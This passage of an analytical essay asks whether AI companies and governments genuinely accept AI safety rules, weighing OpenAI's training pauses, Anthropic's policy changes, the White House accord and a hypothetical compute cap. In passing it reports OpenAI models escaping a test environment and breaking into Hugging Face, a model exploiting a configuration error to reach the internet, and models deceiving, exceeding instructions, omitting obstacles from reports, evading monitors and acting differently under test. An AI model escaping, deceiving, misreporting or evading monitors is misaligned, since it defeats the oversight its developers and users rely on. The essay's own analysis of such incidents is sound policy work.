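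Legal exposure may have contributed, because it is much harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise that it has openly withdrawn. The FTC's inquiry into AI companies almost certainly didn't cause the change. Axios (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* at the end of September that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so it began well after the February revision. A wish to keep customers' trust can't explain the revision, which could only have harmed that trust, although most customers probably never read the policy.

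Anthropic notes that it could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. An insincere company could have chosen this quieter option. In the critical blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with more integrity for ending its commitments openly than it would have shown by silently breaking them later. This openness suggests that Anthropic takes its statements seriously, but a careful lawyer would also have advised it.

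Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors. Yet Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new models, the first and longest stage of their training, by six weeks. It said it wanted to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The policy didn't require the delay unless Anthropic believed it had a significant lead, so without that belief, a company concerned only with keeping its published promises would have had no reason to delay. Anthropic may have been reciprocating, because OpenAI had also paused by then. It may also have been concerned about investors, because it was about to sell shares to the public and another accident would have come at a very bad time.

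### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned runs on hold, but continued smaller ones. The paused training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days and that training resumed on 1 October.

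OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody outside OpenAI can verify this, but the dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. The two pauses lasted a total of 25 days. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September report from Mozilla that put the leading American models just over four months ahead of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. If OpenAI lost a day of that lead for every day of pause, it lost about a fifth of the lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because other work continued. OpenAI also launched its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the first pause.

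The new monitoring may burden OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of computers, the company can do only about 83 percent (1/1.2) as much of that work as before. The pauses ended after 25 days, but the monitoring will use computing power for as long as it is required.

These costs are real, but the safeguards also protected OpenAI from its own models. Another escape could have damaged its systems, brought lawsuits and frightened customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and each is a possible claimant. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insists the new measures were not simply a reaction to the July break-in. Some responded to a separate finding on 7 August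 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, which is the kind of trigger a safety framework is supposed to contain. But OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the break-in, and it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring, when outsiders had little reason to look, hadn't covered all training and use of models with tools.

We can use Bayes' rule with invented probabilities to estimate how strongly the pauses indicate that a company accepts the rule. Suppose a company that accepts the rule would pause after such an incident 90 percent of the time, and a company with only the usual fears about lawsuits and customers would do so 60 percent of the time. The pause then multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.5, raising an even chance to 60 percent.

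The facts count more clearly against two of the rival explanations. A pause by OpenAI alone burdens OpenAI, so its direct purpose can't be to burden competitors, although a company with a record of restraint may find it easier to argue for rules later. Simple reciprocity doesn't fit either, because OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and no competitor had announced a similar halt for it to respond to.

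Legal exposure remains a possible explanation for the precautions. Reuters (2026) reported on 30 September, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an official had confirmed the inquiry. OpenAI may have known about it earlier, which would have given its lawyers a reason to recommend visible precautions. But the break-in alone would have given them that reason.

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning. It resumed training three days later and announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, before resuming, the company sent teams of AI agents to attack its defenses and fixed the flaws they found. The day before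 the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI systems, reported further weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Waiting for outsiders to confirm that the new defenses worked would have cost OpenAI more and been better evidence that it accepted its safety commitments.

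### Why OpenAI shelved a finished model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task, according to Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The upgrade therefore came between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released 6.1, and GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout.

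Jackson thinks the decision to hold back the model deserves credit, but objects to a private company making it. The decision is weaker evidence of acceptance than the training pauses. Businesses want an AI agent to stay within its authority and report honestly on its work, so the faults that kept the model back were also product faults. A carmaker that delays a car with bad brakes may care about pedestrians, but it also wants to protect its future sales. Customers would have noticed many of the failures themselves, so the trust explanation predicts the same decision.

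A better test is whether OpenAI held the replacement, GPT-6.2, to the same standard. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI had held back 6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. The published comparison is with GPT-6, not 6.1, so 6.2 may still be a large improvement on 6.1. The release does show that OpenAI was willing to put out a model with a similar fault once it judged the fault small enough.

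OpenAI disclosed these results voluntarily, which a company concerned only with appearances might not have done. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, the company says that its new requirements delay its models. The two-month gap between the cancelled model and its successor supports this claim, but it is only one case.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's provisions. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

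At least two of the signatories had promised little that was new. Anthropic's policy already provided for staff to report breaches and for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its own procedures. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board can oversee the company's safety decisions, and METR and Redwood had already examined some of its internal systems. So far, the accord has probably required only an auditor's fee and some staff time from these companies, which is trivial compared with 25 days without training. Their signatures are therefore not evidence of whether they have accepted the rules. The accord may demand more of the other four signatories.

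The accord binds only the companies that signed it, so it can't directly burden outside competitors. Some signatories may have hoped it would persuade Congress to leave the industry alone. That motive seems unlikely for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both asked for stricter common rules in the following months, but it remains possible for Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

Reciprocity would give companies a good reason to sign if the accord let them see what the others were doing, but it seems not to have done so. Two months later, OpenAI still complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the company's latest proposals. If each signatory's auditor reports only to that company's board, competitors learn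 nothing from the audits.

An older voluntary arrangement has the same defect, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a company is following terms they haven't read. In June Trump signed an executive order under which companies can share their most advanced models with the government before release, but don't have to (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked the White House to publish the framework behind the order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

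### Calls for rules that would bind everyone

At the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. Hours earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented his own proposals for laws on the pace of development. OpenAI said it wanted common standards so that cautious companies could continue without falling behind careless ones. We would expect this from a player in a prisoner's dilemma who wants to cooperate but doesn't trust the others.

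We would expect the same from a company that wants to hobble its competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held". He added that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper models, many of them Chinese, when they need to raise money from the public. OpenAI reportedly also supports a bill in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

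Looking at which companies each rule would hurt helps to separate concern for safety from commercial interest. Chip restrictions would mostly hurt Chinese competitors, so OpenAI's support for them isn't evidence about its attitude to safety. A limit on capabilities would affect the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, so it would be an odd choice for a leading company trying to hold back its competitors. But the safeguards required at the limit might be too expensive for smaller companies that reached it later, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce it.

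OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, and outsiders can't check them. A company that cheated under such a rule would have a fair chance of escaping notice. Cooperation would then require more patience, as it did when a navy could seize boats for two seasons before anyone found out.

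Staff at both companies are now debating restraint that would require a larger commercial sacrifice. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, and Exame's account of the Axios report gives the options as keeping future models inside the laboratories or halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has committed to either option for its next generation of models. A company gives up less than it appears to when it doesn't release a model, because it can still use the model for its own research, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk. A company that halted training would also give up the research benefits, so a halt would be better evidence that it accepts the rule, especially if its competitors carried on.

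## How to tell whether a government's adherence to AI rules is genuine

When a company halts a training run, outsiders can roughly estimate what it gave up. Governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, but they have hardly had to give up anything to keep them, so we can't tell from their compliance whether they would keep a promise that went against their interests. For each promise, we can ask which interest would explain it and when keeping it would start to require a sacrifice.

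### Promises that already suit the governments that made them

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of coincidence of interest. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people must make any decision to use them, as Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, and any leader has an obvious reason not to let software start a war that could kill him. Keeping the promise would conflict with a government's interests if it feared that an enemy could destroy its leaders before they ordered a counterattack. The Soviet Union had this fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a system that would have let a few officers in a bunker launch the remaining missiles after a first strike on Moscow. By most accounts, its designers considered removing the officers too but decided against it. As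 far as outsiders know, neither Washington nor Beijing has faced such a choice since 2024.

Donald Trump and Xi may have extended the idea to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Volný adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned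 no specific limits on military systems.

It is also unclear what human involvement requires. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or only approve a whole operation in advance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A commander who accepted every recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording, so a state could comply with this understanding without changing its behavior.

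The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is more detailed. More than fifty states endorsed it, though China and Russia did not. It isn't legally binding, but it calls on states to test their military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch a system off. The Pentagon already had a directive with similar requirements, so the declaration required almost no change from the United States, and most of the other endorsers had little military AI to restrain. The first text also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the version it issued in November 2023.

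The European Union's AI Act works by coercion, mainly of companies. Regulators can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice, so a company's compliance is poor evidence that it agrees with the ban. The Act is also weak evidence of commitment by the governments that passed it, because most of the largest AI companies are American. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation in November 2023, when the planned rules for general-purpose models threatened to burden the French startup Mistral and the German startup Aleph Alpha. They lost, and the final Act contains binding rules for such models.

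The Act does not cover military or national-security uses, and each member state decides how far regulators may fine its own public bodies. But it lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. France and some other governments wanted wider exceptions. Of all these commitments, the limit on facial recognition comes closest to making a state give up something it evidently wanted. We could learn more from how police forces behave when a case falls just outside the list.

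### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI again in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that this was the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. The White House announced the channel in a package that also covered tolls on international waterways and Iran's nuclear program, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China therefore had reasons to take part that were unrelated to AI risk. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warmth towards Trump in Shenzhen as a way to stop the United States from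 adding more chip restrictions.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that the two governments would meet again by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that both sides had confirmed 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Even if it did, attending required little of each government beyond its officials' time.

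Trump's statements about AI rules don't help much either, because a president can tell different audiences different things without consequence. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The incident channel could become a real test of whether a government's adherence is genuine. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, either government could now assure the other that it wasn't launching a deliberate attack. If Chinese engineers have noticed an American company's agents in their network, Washington gains by calling at once, because silence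 would look like guilt. Both governments will probably use the channel for this kind of coordination without caring about any norm.

The call is much harder to make if nobody in China has noticed the intrusion, because Washington would have to admit a breach that might otherwise stay hidden, and perhaps explain how the agents got in. A government that reported such incidents anyway would give good evidence that it accepts a duty to report. Observers would have trouble counting the incidents it didn't report, as with any rule that can be broken in secret.

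The channel's terms will determine whether such a duty exists. In the Straits Times' explainer, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer the calls. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the governments should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if they don't. In a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Either reporting rules or pre-release requirements could deepen the agreement.

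### Whether the motive matters if the conduct is right

For many rules, a government's motive for complying doesn't matter. An inspector can count training runs without knowing why a government kept to a limit, and people who escape a catastrophe won't care about its reasons. Two governments that want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack need only agree on how to send a warning, just as the navies needed only to agree on white lanterns. Neither gains by breaking such an agreement on its own, so the agreement is self-enforcing.

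The motive starts to matter when a breach would pay and outsiders might miss it. As with the fishing boats, a government breaks an AI rule if V − C − dL > w, where V is now the value of a breach, C the cost of carrying it out, d the chance of discovery, L the resulting loss and w the weight of the rule itself. We can rearrange this to find how likely discovery must be for the government to comply:

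d ≥ (V − C − w)/L.

The table sets C at 1 and L at 10, and the other numbers are also invented.

| Value of a breach (V) | Chance of discovery needed if w = 0 | Chance of discovery needed if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 10% |
| 8 | 70% | 50% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough | 90% |

A government that gives the rule a weight w of 2 needs 20 percentage points less monitoring (w divided by L). If inspectors have a 60 percent chance of catching a breach, they can hold an indifferent government to the rule only until V reaches 7, but a committed one until V reaches 9. Acceptance therefore provides a safety margin if monitoring turns out worse, or temptation greater, than the negotiators expected.

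Both are likely with AI. A developer can copy a model's weights without leaving any physical trace, and can train a model on computers rented in another country. The United States tightened its own rules on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in overseas data centers. The change also altered what Chinese companies could expect to train. Negotiators may need years to agree on a treaty whose payoffs can change within weeks. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that "our interests will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If he is right, coincidence of interest will not support AI rules for long.

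### A cap on training compute

Suppose that two governments, A and B, agree that for three years nobody in either country will train a model with more than 10²⁸ operations (additions and multiplications). This limit is a thousand times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. At the end of the three years, observers want to know whether either government accepted the rule. They can learn far more if they prepare before the governments sign.

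They should begin with a published forecast of what each country would do without the agreement. The table shows an invented one.

| Largest training run without the agreement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 12 × 10²⁸ |
| B | 0.3 × 10²⁸ | 0.8 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

The cap makes A give up half of its largest run in the first year and more than nine-tenths of it in the third. B gives up nothing until the third year, so its compliance in the first two isn't evidence that its adherence is genuine. A forecast also needs a margin of error. If forecasters put B's figure for the second year anywhere between 0.5 and 1.3 × 10²⁸, they can't tell whether the cap made any difference that year.

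Independent forecasters should make these estimates, because each government gains by exaggerating its plans. B could announce a run of 5 × 10²⁸ it never meant to carry out, then claim credit for cancelling it. Russia benefited from a similarly high baseline under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels. The collapse of Soviet industry had already cut those emissions by about a third, so Russia could comply without doing anything and had spare allowances to sell. Chip deliveries, power contracts and data center construction are better evidence of what a country would train than its officials' statements.

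The evidence on China is mixed. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that development matters more than anything else and that regulators should focus on making systems reliable rather than on slowing progress. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that other Chinese experts there also opposed American companies' calls for a slowdown. If the government agrees with them, it wouldn't limit training without an agreement. But Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in making chips. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, China might keep within a cap for years because it couldn't exceed it.

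The agreement should also list in advance the occasions when interest and obligation are likely to conflict. The next table is from B's point of view. Its last three columns assume that B already has enough chips to exceed the cap.

| Why B keeps to the cap | B gets enough chips to exceed it | A exceeds it | Inspectors lose access for six months | Penalties lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the chips (coincidence) | Exceeds it | Has already exceeded it | Has already exceeded it | Has already exceeded it |
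| It fears penalties (coercion) | Keeps to it | Keeps to it | Exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| It wants A to hold back too (cooperation) | Keeps to it if patient | Exceeds it | Exceeds it if A is unlikely to find out | Keeps to it |
| It accepts the rule | Keeps to it | Keeps to it, or openly suspends it | Keeps to it | Keeps to it |

The table omits coordination because a government gains by exceeding the cap even when others comply. B's behavior is most informative when inspections stop, since a government that complied because of coercion or cooperation would breach the cap if it expected to get away with it. Suppose B would keep to the cap during the gap in inspections 80 percent of the time if it accepted the rule and 30 percent of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, keeping to the cap would raise an observer's confidence that B accepts the rule from 50 to 73 percent. A year of compliance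 under full inspection, when B would comply 97 percent of the time if it accepted the rule and 93 percent if it didn't, would raise it only to 51 percent.

When A exceeds the cap, how B responds is more informative than whether it responds. We would expect a government that sincerely thinks the rule binds only while others keep it to say so and suspend its obligations in public. A government that had been waiting for an excuse might do the same, but one that secretly started a large training run while still professing the rule would look much worse on any account.

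Technical progress provides another test. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁸ operations produces a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁸ at the start, so the cap no longer limits what the negotiators cared about. A government that accepts the cap's purpose would propose lowering it, while one that finds the cap convenient has no reason to. If neither government proposes a change, that is evidence against the sincerity of both, however well they have kept to the cap.

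### Finding out later what a government did

All of this depends on learning what B did when it thought nobody was looking. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors who returned after six months could ask the owner to account for the snapshots. But if B knew the chips kept such records, its restraint during the gap would be weaker evidence that it accepted the rule, because it would have expected inspectors to discover a violation. B's belief that it would be caught would help enforce the cap but make its motives harder to judge.

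They could compromise by opening only a small random sample of the records. If B knows that inspectors will open 5 percent of them, and that it would lose 10 if they discovered a breach, then dL is only 0.5 for a breach at a single site. B would still be strongly tempted, and its conduct at the sampled sites would show how it usually responds. Observers can also wait for unplanned evidence, such as a defector's account. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the secret Soviet germ-weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program years after Moscow had promised not to have one. Such evidence can take decades to appear, too late to help decide whether to renew a three-year agreement.

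If a dozen countries joined the cap, observers could compare how they behave under different levels of enforcement. Inspection schedules should be assigned by lot, because if governments chose their own, those with nothing to hide would choose the strictest. Half the parties could be inspected every quarter and half once a year, with the two groups swapping after eighteen months. If a government trains just as little under the light schedule as under the strict one, frequent inspection isn't what holds it back. If its training runs grow when inspections become rarer, it probably gives the rule little weight. Governments may refuse to sign a treaty that deliberately treats them unequally, even though each would have the same chance of drawing either schedule.

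Some agreements will have to rely on testing the AI models themselves. Bessent says that the United States and China expect to exchange methods for doing this before models are released. Models, like governments, are hard to judge from their observed conduct, because they can behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, and a group of people would have done so 92 percent of the time. In the same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that recognizing a test makes models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Good conduct in tests that a model can recognize therefore may not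 continue in real use.

### When enforcement weakens the motive

Scott and Stephan warn in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that strict inspection with heavy penalties can backfire. This matters for a compute cap, where a breach could be worth a great deal and such enforcement is the obvious remedy. They cite studies of private contracts that provide some evidence that coercive sanctions crowd out the parties' own reasons for keeping their word. A well-known example is the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten day-care centers in Haifa. Six of the centers began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt that they owed it to the teachers to come on time, until the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could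 buy.

Suppose breaching the cap would bring a government a net gain of 5 before any penalty, so V − C = 5. At first the expected penalty dL is 2 and the government gives the rule a weight w of 4. The total of 6 is more than 5, so the government complies. Strong enforcement then raises dL to 5 but lowers w to 2. The total is now 7, so compliance is more secure. If enforcement later lapses and dL returns to 2 while w stays at 2, the total falls to 4 and the government breaks the rule. Without the period of strong enforcement, the total would have stayed at 6 and the government would have kept complying.

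It isn't clear how far this applies to states. The evidence comes from individuals, and a ministry whose staff changes every few years may have no attachment to lose. Scott and Stephan acknowledge the differences but think states and individuals are similar enough for the comparison to be useful. The same thing could also plausibly happen through domestic politics, because a government that keeps to a cap under threat from a rival may look weak at home, and its successor may campaign against the cap for that reason.

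Scott and Stephan argue that the best structure for an agreement depends on its goals and context, and that coercion should have little or no part in a substantial number of agreements. They think domestic courts are right not to enforce an agreement unless its framers have clearly signaled that they want this. Their argument is compatible with the finding by Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need penalties. A compute cap is deep for at least one party, and a government that gave the rule a weight of 2 would still break it if the temptation were 12 and nobody could punish the violation. For a cap, the extra security from penalties is probably worth some loss of goodwill.

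The incident channel is different because it depends on governments volunteering information the other side doesn't have. The 玉渊谭天 commentary calls for consequences for governments that fail to report. But if a report also brought sanctions for the incident itself, officials would have another reason to stay silent. At the Hong Kong forum, the Chinese expert Gong Ke recommended aviation as a model for AI safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Aviation encourages reporting partly by protecting people who report. In the United States, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Two governments could similarly agree not to retaliate when one promptly reports an escaped agent.

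Strong enforcement would also make acceptance harder to detect. If nearly every government complies under strict inspection, committed and indifferent governments have the same record, so an observer learns almost nothing about their motives from it. The best time to look for those motives may be before the penalties take effect or after they have lapsed.
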